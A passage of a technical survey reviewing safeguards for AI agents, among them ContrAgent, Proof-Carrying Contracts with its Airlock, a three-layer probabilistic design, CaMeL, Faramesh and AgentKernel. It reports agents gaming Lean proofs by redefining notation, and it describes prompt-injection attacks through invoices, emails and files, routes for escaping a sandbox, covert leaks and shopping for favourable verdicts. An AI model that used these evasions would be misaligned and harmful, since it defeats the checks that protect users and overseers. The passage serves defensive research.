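| FAIL | The guarantee has failed and cannot recover, and the assumption has not permanently failed |
| ACTIVE | Neither has happened, though a required action may still be outstanding |

In the pure theory, an agent whose assumption has failed is free to do anything. When ContrAgent supervises a live agent, however, it blocks on either IDLE or FAIL. It can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but it can't undo what the tool has already done. When it reviews a recorded run, it reports the two kinds of failure separately, so an operator knows whether to investigate the agent or its surroundings.

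This separation works only for assumptions that ContrAgent can observe. If the supplier register returns a fraudster's account number in the usual format, every test on the result can pass. ContrAgent would then report ACTIVE even though the assumption that matters is false.

The main live experiment used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, some of which forbid what the customer wants. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains:

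| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. One would expect this of a design-enforced property, since the verdict on a given call doesn't depend on which model made it. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, though, 68% instead of 90%.

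The 98% needs some caution, because when Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the contracts caught only about 75%. They attribute the rest to violations that the contracts do not cover. ContrAgent enforces only the rules it has, so someone still has to write the right ones. In these experiments, a language model drafted the contracts and people inspected them.

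The researchers tested ContrAgent on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Hempel and colleagues also used, by replaying recorded attacks on 22 models. ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. The paper also reports a rate of 0.79% for GPT-4o, but with contracts learned from the same attacks used in the test. The 11.1% result also benefited from the benchmark's own answers, which the contracts used to determine which recipients were legitimate for each task. A company would have to get that information from somewhere else. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a monitor on tool calls could not block them.

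Another test used recorded customer-service conversations from the τ²-bench benchmark. Claude 3.7 achieved the right outcome on all four attempts for 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but always broke a rule in at least one of the four. The usual violation, sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, was minor. With that rule excluded, all four attempts were correct and compliant for 19% to 59% of tasks.

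ContrAgent's most relevant feature for a safety case is that it distinguishes failed assumptions from violated guarantees, but none of the benchmarks measured whether it does so correctly. The paper checks that individual contracts are satisfiable and looks for conflicts between them, but leaves composition and refinement across several agents to future work. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report every event faithfully, so its trusted computing base must include that software.

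### Three layers and the chain rule

So far, a guarantee either holds or does not. For many properties of agents, the most anyone can offer is a probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a way to combine such guarantees. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents before 15:00, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model writes the plan, which then goes through three layers of checks:

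- The user layer checks meaning and policy. It would reject a plan that omits the water or enters a room during a rest period.
- The operational layer checks the state of the environment. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer checks physical feasibility while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into its path and limits the force of its arm.

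Each layer has a contract, and its guarantee is supposed to satisfy the next layer's assumption. The operational layer assumes an authorised plan, and the functional layer assumes an approved environment and speed limit. If the functional layer cannot continue, for example because someone has moved the furniture, it reports back so that the robot can make a new plan.

Let U, O and F be the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The probability that all three hold is:

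P(U, O and F) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U, O)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(O | U) is the operational layer's success rate on plans for which the user layer's guarantee held. This may differ from its success rate on all plans. If each of the three factors is 0.99, their product is about 0.970, and we would expect at least one guarantee to fail in about 30 of 1,000 tasks.

The formula is exact even if the layers don't fail independently, but it requires the right conditional probabilities. If an engineer knows only that each layer succeeds 99% of the time overall, the combined figure could be anywhere from 97%, if the failures never coincide, to 99%, if they always do. Coinciding failures raise the combined figure here because every layer has to succeed, but they are harmful where safeguards back each other up, which is the problem of common-cause failure.

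The product also leaves out the chain's first assumption, that an authorised person made the request. If someone steals a caregiver's password, the 0.970 no longer applies. Other assumptions enter partway along the chain. For example, the force limits depend on an accurate model of how the robot moves, which the operational layer does not supply.

The paper's numerical example contains errors. It multiplies 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 to get 0.857, but a second formula, also exact, gives 0.826 for the same system. The inputs are inconsistent because the conditional probabilities imply that the user and operational layers fail together 4.3% of the time, while the second calculation assumes 2%. A third formula gives 0.830, which the paper mislabels as a lower bound. It is an upper bound because the formula does not subtract the cases in which all three layers fail together, so anyone using it as a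 safety margin would overstate the system's safety. The errors do not affect the chain rule or the paper's simplest lower bound, which uses only the overall success rates and gives 0.770.

### Could a single layer be enough?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that enforcing safety in a single layer is "categorically insufficient", which is a stronger claim than that three layers are useful. Their argument is about when information becomes available. The same plan might be checked on two days, with Room 15 open on one and closed on the other. A checker that has only the plan as input must return the same result on both days, so it will be wrong on one. Similarly, the same plan in the same building can end safely or in a collision, depending on how the robot and the people around it move.

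This shows that a single check made before the robot looks at its surroundings cannot cover everything, but it does not show that a system needs three separate components. According to an appendix, one component could check all three matters in sequence, but this would count as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. Under that definition, a successful single-component design could never be a counterexample. The remaining argument is that explicit boundaries make each stage easier to audit and its success rate easier to measure. That seems right, but it is only a practical reason to prefer three layers.

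The proof also requires the system to authorise a plan's meaning before it observes the world. The paper justifies this order on the grounds that actions are often irreversible. But observing is usually harmless. A payment agent can read the register, the invoice and the supplier's status before anything checks the payment against policy. It often has to, because a policy such as "pay only for goods we have received" depends on facts about the world. One check after reading and before paying could cover both policy and environment. A payment also has no physical trajectory, so the functional layer has little to do. Three layers therefore suit robots better than agents that work only with software.

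The paper cites as supporting evidence one benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, and another on which attacks succeeded more than 84% of the time. It acknowledges that these results are only consistent with its argument. Neither benchmark compares a one-layer system with a three-layer one, the experiment that would help most.

The paper also discusses four alternative views. The first is that developers could train safety into the model. The paper argues that training complements contracts but probably cannot replace them, because certifiers need something they can check. The second is that guarantees should be yes-or-no. The paper agrees where this is achievable, but argues that it is not achievable for a whole system with a language model and unreliable sensors. A safety case can contain both yes-or-no and probabilistic guarantees, since the £20,000 cap needs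 no probability for the model's behaviour even if "the agent pays the right supplier" does. The third is a concern about delay, and the paper limits its proposal to agents that have time to plan. Finally, the paper concedes that its architecture does not guarantee usefulness, since a layer that blocked every action would count as safe.

### Estimating the probabilities

The chain rule gives a reliable result only if the probabilities put into it are reliable, and nobody yet has a sound way to estimate them for language-model agents. Standard methods assume that observations are independent and come from the same distribution, but each step of an agent's run depends on what came before. If an agent misreads a policy at its second step, the next 50 steps may all repeat the mistake, so 50 observations from one run can contain little more information than one.

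Bensalem and colleagues review several statistical methods that relax the independence assumption. Some allow dependence within a sequence, and others remain valid however long the tester keeps collecting data but give wider margins. Bensalem and colleagues say that none of these methods handles changing behaviour, different kinds of layers and a shared language model all at once, so they describe their formulas as a "certification target rather than deployable certificates".

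Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. If each 0.99 is an estimate that could be off by 0.01 in either direction, the product could be as low as 0.941, which would mean 59 failures in 1,000 tasks instead of 30. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all three do may be as low as 85%. When a supplier updates the language model, the contracts stay the same, but engineers have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs.

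In the classical theory of contracts, a guarantee lapses completely if its assumption is even slightly wrong. Bensalem and colleagues also propose contracts in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee proportionately. Engineers can already do this for quantities such as time and speed, where they can measure how far a value lies outside its limit. Plans written in ordinary language have no comparable measure. For example, "Pay Smith Ltd" and "Pay Smyth Ltd" differ by one letter, but the money may go to different companies.

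## A proved agent architecture and the assumptions outside its proof

A payment service handles account numbers and register entries, but the company wants the right firms to receive their money. Someone has to argue that correct entries lead to correct payments in the world. *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, 1997) sets out the standard form for this argument in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve. A recent design for AI agents uses the same form, with much of the argument proved mathematically.

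### From a specification to a requirement

Zave and Jackson distinguish the machine that engineers build from its environment, the part of the world that matters to the project. A requirement is a property that the customer wants, and a specification is a desired property that engineers can implement directly. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes its definitions from Zave and Jackson's paper.

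A specification gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment, according to Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*. The programmer can therefore do a perfect job and still produce something useless, if whoever wrote the specification was wrong about the environment. To rule this out, an engineer has to show that:

specification, assumptions and domain properties ⊨ requirement

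The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The statements on the left must also be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. Zave writes that the framework lets engineers determine exactly when requirements engineering has succeeded.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a controller that should release a car's handbrake when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so its specification is to release the brake when a variable shows the motor speeding up. Showing that this specification achieves the goal requires four assumptions: the variable matches the motor, the brake releases when the controller commands it, the motor speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator, and the driver presses it only when she wants to start. On a hot day the third assumption is false, because the air conditioning also speeds up the motor. The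 controller then meets its specification by releasing the brake while the driver wants to stay put.

Van Lamsweerde calls an assumption an "expectation" if it prescribes behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as how the driver uses the pedal. Someone may have to make an expectation true, for example by writing procedures for people to follow. The category comes close to singling out assumptions about people, but it also includes assumptions about sensors and brake parts.

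### A proof with every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes an architecture for agents that people cannot inspect or do not trust. For example, a family's assistant might hire a travel agency's agent, and the agency might prefer hotels that pay it a commission. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language. ("Contract" here means an agreement between parties, not a pair of conditions as in assume-guarantee theory.) The agent then works inside the Airlock, an isolated environment that holds the money, documents and passwords the contract covers. Each tool call must come with a mathematical proof that it complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

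The Airlock's software is open, and both parties can verify which version is running before they sign, so it does not matter much who hosts it. The paper's main example is a contract for a three-night trip:

| Part of the contract | Term |
|---|---|
| Budget | At most €2,000 in commitments, including fees |
| Passport | Goes only to the designated consulate |
| Hotels | Each has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
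| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Fee | €300 held in escrow, separate from the budget, which the agency receives when its agent proves the goal |
| Refund | The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

In the paper's illustration, the agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement the agent must prove is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the first verdict stands. It then requests a rating for Hotel Aurora, gets an 8 and books it for €900. Later, an email supposedly from the visa office gives a new address for the passport. The agent tries to send the passport there, but the Airlock blocks it because the address is not the consulate's. The agent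 also tries to claim its fee early but fails because the visa is still pending. Once the visa has arrived and all three nights are booked, the agent proves the goal and the agency receives €300 without further approval from the family.

The Airlock does not detect the commission or recognise the email as a prompt injection. It only checks a statement about each call. To form that statement, it uses a model of the tool, D(i, s, s′), which covers every state s′ that the records may reach during a call with input i that starts from state s. If C(s′) means that s′ satisfies the contract's constraints, the agent has to prove:

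for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′)

For the €900 booking, the committed total starts at zero and is either zero or €900 during the call, both under €2,000. The agent must prove the statement for every compliant state s consistent with what it can see, because some records may be hidden from it. It must also prove that the model allows at least one s′. Otherwise, a call the model does not cover would pass because there would be nothing to check.

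The world may change while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock runs a control routine between calls. This routine can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. The agent chooses how many control steps its proof will allow for, and the proof expires if the call has not started within that number.

Ciliberto and colleagues compare their approach with fixed rules. A rule that caps each night at €600 would keep the trip within €2,000, but it would reject a first night at €900 followed by two at €500, which cost only €1,900. This comparison slightly overstates the design's advantage, because a running total like the payment service's would accept the same bookings without any proofs. Simple checks could also handle the passport and hotel clauses. Proofs seem more useful when no short program can decide whether a call is safe, for example because the answer depends on hidden information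 and many possible replies from a service.

### Seven assumptions

The paper's main theorems rest on seven assumptions. The last column gives an illustration of how each could fail in the travel contract.

| Assumption | In plain words | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets the agent "prove" that 5 is at least 7 |
| A2, coverage | Each tool's model includes every state the records can reach during a call | The booking tool records a fee that its model leaves out |
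| A3, initialization and control | The contract starts only when its constraints hold, and the Airlock's own steps keep them true | The Airlock waits too long and the contract is still open after 30 days |
| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock follows its procedure and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, at most once | The passport's recipient changes between the check and the sending |
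| A5, fidelity | The records remain a valid description of the world | A hotel charges more than the recorded limit |
| A6, adequacy | If the records comply with the contract, the world they describe is safe | The contract leaves out something the family needs |
| A7, isolation | The agent can affect the records and the world only through calls that the Airlock runs | The agent finds a network connection and emails the hotel itself |

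These assumptions are premises of the theorems, and some can be proved. Whoever prepares the contract has to prove A3 once, before the contract starts, and can sometimes prove A6 too.

Theorem 1 states that, given A1 to A4, the records satisfy the contract's constraints at every moment until the contract closes. This holds because the contract starts in a compliant state, and each accepted call and control step keeps it compliant. But the theorem covers only the records, so a family could overspend while its ledger still showed a total within budget.

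### Fidelity and adequacy

Let w be the state of the world, and let ρ(w, s) mean that the records s validly describe w. A valid description can be partial or cautious. For example, a recorded upper limit on a payment is valid for any charge below it.

Fidelity requires ρ to hold when the contract starts and to keep holding during every call and control step. Adequacy requires that:

if ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w)

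This has the same form as Zave and Jackson's argument. C is what the machine enforces, ρ connects the records to the environment, and Safe is the requirement.

For payments, the paper works out both conditions in an appendix. The Airlock keeps a ledger in which it reserves an amount for each payment before it asks the payment provider to issue an instruction with a spending limit. For each payment, ρ means that:

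amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount reserved

The total charged across all payments cannot exceed the total reserved, and the contract keeps the total reserved within €2,000. The family therefore cannot pay more than €2,000, which establishes adequacy.

Fidelity depends on both the Airlock and the provider. The Airlock must reserve each amount before issuing the instruction, never lower a reservation, and be the only one able to issue instructions. The provider must keep all charges, including fees, within each limit. For example, the Airlock might reserve €1,900 and the hotels might charge all of it. If the provider then lets one hotel add €150 in fees, the family has paid €2,050 while the ledger still shows €1,900, even though every proof the agent gave was correct. If a provider normally allows some excess over its limits, the Airlock must reserve that extra amount too.

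Bookings are harder because a record can mean either that a hotel confirmed a room or that it is still holding the room. Only the first remains true after a cancellation. Authentication shows who sent the confirmation, but not whether the hotel will honour it. If the family wants the record to mean that the room is still held, somebody has to show that hotels keep confirmed rooms until a stated expiry time and that no confirmation has expired when the agency collects its fee.

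Theorem 3 combines these conditions. Under A1 to A6, the records describe the world when the contract starts, and they still describe it after every later operation. By Theorem 1, the records also satisfy the constraints throughout. Adequacy then implies that the world is safe at every moment until the contract closes. The proof is short, and most of the work in applying it to a real system would be supporting its premises.

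Adequacy also depends on whether Safe expresses what people want. As printed, the travel contract's formal goal requires a hotel for each of three nights but does not name a city. An agent could satisfy it with highly rated hotels in three different countries. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a similar contract, which requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. A proof that C implies Safe would not reveal either mistake if Safe had the same omission.

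### Isolation and every agent

Coverage and fidelity apply to everything that happens while a tool runs, including anything the agent does by other means. Suppose the agent can send the passport to a stranger from an ordinary email account. If it does, either the records stay the same and no longer describe the world, so fidelity fails, or they change to show the disclosure and violate the contract. A tool model that left out this possibility would fail coverage, and one that included it would make the call impossible to prove safe. Counting the old records as a valid description even after the leak would avoid both problems, but then adequacy would fail.

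Isolation removes the other routes. Ciliberto and colleagues compare a real run of a tool with a reference run, in which the tool gets the same input but none of the agent's processes are running. Hotels, banks and the clock carry on as usual. Under A7, anything that can happen to the records or the world during the real run can also happen during a reference run. Engineers can therefore establish coverage and fidelity once, without any agent present, and apply the results to every agent. This is complete mediation plus the condition that an agent cannot influence a tool after the call has started.

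Theorem 5 puts the results together. For every agent, including a malicious one, and for any sequence of requests and proofs, the world stays safe from the start of the contract until it closes. For a contract like the travel example, the theorem adds that:

- the fee procedure begins only if the goal holds in the world at that moment
- the Airlock ends the contract early only if it has found one of the agreed reasons
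- the fee or refund procedure begins by the deadline.

The architecture does not guarantee that anyone gets a trip. The agent may fail to find a hotel or a proof, and a bank may fail to complete a transfer that the Airlock has ordered.

The paper claims that none of its assumptions depends on the agent. This is right about the theorem, which needs no premise about the agent's intentions or reasoning. Replacing the agent with a more capable one leaves the proof intact, but it can weaken the evidence for A1 and A7. People often trust a sandbox partly because nothing has escaped from it so far, and a more capable agent may find a way out that earlier ones missed. It may also find a bug in the proof checker.

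If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent reads, even if the Airlock checks every tool call. The travel contract hides the passport's contents from the agent, but the agent still reads emails and booking records. The family has to either let the model provider see them or require the model to run on protected hardware.

### What Lean has checked

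Agenra's monitor uses the proof language Lean. When the agent requests a call, Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proof that comes with the request. The researchers also used Lean to write formal definitions for the architecture and check proofs of its general results. The paper describes this second use in only one short paragraph and refers readers to a public code repository to see which results the checked proofs correspond to.

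A checked proof of Theorem 3 establishes that safety follows from A1 to A6. Lean can also check proofs about particular tools, such as a proof that the payment routine reserves money before spending it. These proofs apply to the running code only if it matches the code in the proof. Lean cannot establish that a payment provider respects its limits, that a hotel keeps its rooms or that a sandbox has no holes.

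A correct proof doesn't establish safety if it proves the wrong statement. An agent could redefine the notation so that a safety condition becomes "True", which is trivial to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited changes of notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs. In their design, the Airlock therefore forms the statement from the agreed definitions instead of leaving this to the agent. Other Lean users face the same problem. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* script, for example, compares submitted proofs with the intended specification and guards against extra axioms and code that manipulates the checking environment.

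### Who answers for the remaining assumptions

The paper arranges its assumptions in a tree. The premises of Theorem 3 are at the top, and below each are the more specific conditions that would establish it. For example, fidelity for payments leads down to the order in which the Airlock records and issues instructions, who holds the password and how the provider treats charges. The parties then mark each condition with one or more of four treatments. They can prove it, assign responsibility for it to a named party, mitigate the risk that it fails, or accept that risk. The paper's own assignments are only illustrative. A version for the travel contract might include these entries:

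| Condition | Treatment | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The Airlock reserves money before issuing a payment | Proof | The developer of the payment tool |
| The provider accepts instructions only from the Airlock | Assigned responsibility | The payment provider |
| Charges stay within their limits | Assigned responsibility, with mitigation by comparing statements | The payment provider |
| Booking confirmations show the requested dates and price | Mitigation by checking each reply | The Airlock's operator |
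| The contract covers everything the family cares about | Accepted risk | The family |

Before signing, the parties can record each remaining premise, who accepts responsibility for it, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. A reader of a safety case would need much of the same information. Each entry has a named recipient, like the railway's application conditions, and the tree also links the entry to the theorem that relies on it. If the payment provider changes its rules about who can issue instructions, engineers can follow the branches to find every affected contract, provided someone tells them about the change.

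Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a provider's agreement to answer for failures does not replace evidence that it respects its limits. Compensation can repay an overcharge but cannot undo the leak of a passport. They suggest that a mismatch between payment instructions and bank statements could trigger an automatic refund from reserved funds, but they leave the design of such remedies to future work. A refund tool would need its own proofs of coverage, fidelity and adequacy.

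The four treatments record what the parties do about a condition, but not whether it depends on software or on human judgement. "The provider's server enforces the limit" and "a clerk at the provider reviews unusual charges" could both be listed as assigned responsibilities, though only the second depends on a person's judgement. A safety case would still have to separate conditional properties from judgement-dependent ones.

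### An expert whose verdict counts as true

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so for clauses like this the parties appoint an "expert", a procedure they fix when they sign. In the travel contract, the expert is a language model that uses a set prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews, but it could also be a human reviewer. The expert's verdict counts as true for the purposes of the contract.

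This stipulates an answer but does not establish that it is right. "Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7" is a design-enforced property, because the Airlock rejects any other booking. "Every booked hotel suits the family" is a conditional property if the expert is a language model and a judgement-dependent one if the expert is a person. The paper acknowledges much of this, stating that the record shows which procedure produced a verdict but not whether the verdict was accurate. It treats reliance on the verdict as a question of adequacy.

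The stipulation is still useful because both sides know in advance whose opinion will count, and neither can reopen the matter over a result it dislikes. The agency's agent could not get a better rating for Hotel Belvedere by asking again, although a language model might well have given a different answer the second time.

But the agent can ask about other hotels. Suppose the expert wrongly gives a rating of 7 or more to one in 20 unsuitable hotels. If its errors are independent, an agent that submits 20 unsuitable hotels has about a 64% chance of finding at least one it can book. An agent working for commission would have a reason to do this. Hotels could also write their descriptions to win high ratings, and prompt injection could affect the expert because it is a language model that reads text from strangers. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and adversarial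 cases, specifying what evidence it receives and limiting repeated attempts to get a favourable verdict, but they have not tested how well these measures work.

### The cost of writing contracts and finding proofs

The family no longer has to approve each action, but before signing the contract it has to judge whether the formal clauses capture what it wants. This is hard for people who cannot read the notation, and a mistake affects every later call. The paper suggests using AI "formalizer agents" to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that comply with the contract but nobody would want. A formalizer might, for example, show the family a trip with a flight to one city and a hotel in another. This check would depend on the formalizer finding the important examples and the family reading them carefully.

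The paper proposes "capability modules", which package a tool with its model, its proofs and the conditions it places on outside services. Reusing these modules could reduce the work, since one payment module could serve many contracts with different budgets. Combining modules requires a check like the one for combining assume-guarantee contracts. For instance, earlier payments may still produce charges while a booking is in progress, and the payment module has to allow for them.

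Finding proofs may be the easier problem. The travel contract mostly needs arithmetic and checks of a few cases, which Lean's existing automation can handle, and a separate AI prover can work on harder proofs. But no general procedure can decide every statement a contract might require, and a proof may arrive after its allowance of control steps has run out. If no proof arrives in time, the call does not run, which is safe under the contract but may leave the family without a hotel.

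The paper gives no measurements of these costs and no results from agents doing real tasks. It proposes that an evaluation measure whether contracts capture the intended task, how long proofs take to find and check, and how much useful work agents complete compared with agents under other safeguards. The evaluation would also have to count rejected calls and unfinished tasks.

Some risks come from the agreements themselves. In a negotiation, one party may propose clauses that look reasonable but favour it in ways the other does not notice. Reliable enforcement can also help people carry out harmful agreements, because it makes threats more credible and collusion easier to sustain. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock will run them, but they leave open who should decide. Their results cover only one agent under one contract,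 and they plan a second paper on agents that share resources or subcontract work to each other.

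## What published agent security designs say they do not guarantee

The theorems in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* depend on its assumptions, so leaving one out would be a mathematical error. Most security designs for agents have no theorem that would expose a missing assumption. Their limits appear in threat models, limitations sections and lists of non-goals (protections the design is not meant to provide).

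The papers on four agent security designs differ in how they state what the designs do not guarantee. CaMeL separates an agent's planning from untrusted data, Faramesh checks actions before they run, AgentKernel surrounds the agent with something like an operating system, and PerMIT protects the agent's long-term memory. These are hand-picked examples, so they do not show how often papers state such limits.

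### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that uses two language models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a privileged model that reads the user's request and writes a plan, and a quarantined model that handles untrusted content and returns it in a fixed format. The plan is a short, Python-like program that a restricted interpreter runs.

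Suppose a user asks the payment agent to pay the latest invoice from Smith Ltd. Before either model opens the invoice, the privileged model writes a program to find it, extract the amount and pay it. A line in the invoice ordering a second payment cannot add a step to this program, but it could still corrupt a value, such as the amount that the quarantined model extracts. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its origin and who may access it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm a call.

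The design enforces a check before each call, but people have to write the policies it applies. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions that allow or deny a single call after inspecting it and its arguments. Rules about the order of calls are awkward to express this way, though ContrAgent's contracts can cover them. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, also warn that in organisations with hundreds of tools, separate policy functions could easily duplicate or contradict one another.

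CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which becomes a problem when the user asks the agent to obey a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a competing design, reran CaMeL on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, the privileged model wrote a program that read the instructions one at a time, with a branch for each tool. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose which tools the agent used, which CaMeL's separation was meant to prevent. CaMeL's paper places a similar case, a payment directed by a document, outside its threat model. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently built defences leave much the same cases unsolved, and it treats these cases as a limit of tracking where data came from. That seems right, since a label that marks instructions as coming from the file cannot show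 which of them the user would accept.

Information can also leak without appearing in any tool call's arguments. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. The web server's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Error messages and timing can leak secrets in similar ways. Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL does not inspect what the agent tells its user. If a PDF contains a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address, the agent's summary might repeat it, and the user might comply.

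The protection makes agents less useful, though it is hard to say by how much. Tallam and Miller cite a 67% completion rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from CaMeL's original evaluation, and attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky. They do not give the rate for the same agent without CaMeL, so the figure alone does not show how much CaMeL lowered it. In the reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, turning on the policy checks blocked every attack but made task completion collapse. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, cite another benchmark, AgentDyn, on which the tested versions of CaMeL had zero utility. AgentDyn uses dynamic tasks, and a plan written before the agent has read anything probably adapts badly to what the agent finds.

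The plan also has to handle tool results that the privileged model has never seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, had to add a full description of what every tool returns before the agents were reasonably useful. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. However, deployers must also assume that the descriptions are accurate, because a tool whose real output differs from its description can break the program. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests.

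### Faramesh

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) focuses on enforcing policies and leaves writing them entirely to others, whereas CaMeL comes with a method for writing them. Faramesh puts a checkpoint between the agent and everything it can affect. The checkpoint first converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that requests to "deploy" a service to "prod" and to "release" it to "production" produce the same record. It then checks the record against the current policies and the state of the system, and permits, defers or denies the action. A deferred action waits for something such as a person's approval. A permitted action gets a signed token, and the tool is supposed to refuse any request without one.

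Fatmi claims that Faramesh lets no action run without a permit, that the same action under the same policy and state always gets the same decision, and that a checkpoint failure never results in permission. Faramesh also logs each decision, so an auditor can later work out whether a stricter policy would have stopped the action. These guarantees do not ensure that the policy is good. If the policy permits payments to anybody, Faramesh will permit a payment to a fraudster and log it.

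The abstract states that the correctness of the agent's intent is out of scope, and the evaluation does not cover whether policies are correct. The abstract also claims a formal guarantee that "autonomous systems can safely interact with critical infrastructure", but this does not follow from the other guarantees because it would require a correct policy.

The design's stated trusted computing base consists of the component that standardises actions, the decision engine and the log. It excludes language models, tools and privileged human operators. The design does not aim to prevent hallucinated intent, secure the insides of tools or prevent misuse by privileged people. It also assumes that the systems carrying out actions obey the checkpoint's decisions. Those systems should be listed as trusted too, because a payment tool that ignores the token requirement can pay without a permit, which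 breaks the main guarantee.

Fatmi describes the checkpoint as non-bypassable by construction, but defines any system with a route around it as non-conformant. A later note says the design assumes that the checkpoint is correctly placed on every route, so the deployer has to make it non-bypassable. The design also has a "shadow mode" that records decisions without enforcing them, and the checkpoint would not protect a company that left this mode on after a trial.

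Faramesh acknowledges that it assumes the standard form of an action is complete. It blocks repeats of an identical action unless a policy allows them, which prevents double payments when an agent retries. But if the standard form leaves out the invoice number, Faramesh will treat the second of two genuine £500 payments to the same supplier as a retry.

On a single Apple M1 computer, half of the decisions took at most 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took at most 9.61. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, and a million duplicate requests caused no double executions. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid token, and reports 0.9993 in normal running. By that definition, about seven attempts in 10,000 executed without a valid token, which contradicts the other results. The figure may instead count requests that the tool rejected, but a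 deployer would need to know which. The tests mainly show that the checkpoint is fast, since they don't cover tool safety or whether agents finish their tasks.

### AgentKernel

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Faramesh in one respect, by trying to contain malicious tools as well as misled agents. It treats the agent, including its model and application code, as untrusted. The agent can reach language models, tools and stored memory only through three adapters, which a separate security layer controls.

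Before a tool runs, this layer builds a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use. It enforces the list with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the operating system. The limits also apply to any programs the tool starts. A malicious tool that passed an inspection of its arguments would still be unable to open a file that is not on the list.

AgentKernel combines permissions by taking only what all the relevant parties allow:

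S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

The three sets on the right are the permissions from the developer, the operator and the current context. If an operator grants everything by mistake, the developer's signed limit still applies, so Zou and colleagues say that the guarantees hold even if the policy is misconfigured. In their limitations section, they say that the guarantees assume the policy is correct. The two statements are compatible only because a limit that is tight enough makes up for another that is too generous. The paper leaves open who should write the limits and how to check a tool's declared permissions against what its code does.

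AgentKernel does not guarantee that every memory is labelled correctly. A session might include a trusted preference, a private email and an untrusted web page. If every memory from the session took the most restrictive label, most would be unusable, so AgentKernel labels each memory according to the passages that support it. An attacker who blurs the boundary between two passages may get a memory labelled as more trustworthy than it is. Zou and colleagues accept this risk and rely on the limits on tools as a backstop.

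Their guarantees also assume that nobody can forge signatures, extract the agent's key, bypass the adapters, alter the eBPF checks or steal the signing key of the central identity registry. The guarantees do not cover attacks on the host operating system or leaks through side channels such as timing. The researchers class a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability problem, not a security violation. A payment to the wrong supplier in the register would probably fall into this group, although the company would still lose the money. The paper reports no measurements of speed or security under realistic workloads and leaves formal proofs for later work.

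### A classifier inside the trusted base

AgentKernel's security analysis lists only conventional software in the trusted computing base: the identity registry, the local security kernel, the three adapters, eBPF and the cryptography. The later limitations section adds two language-model classifiers. One checks incoming content for attempts to manipulate the agent, and the other checks whether a doubtful action fits the user's goal.

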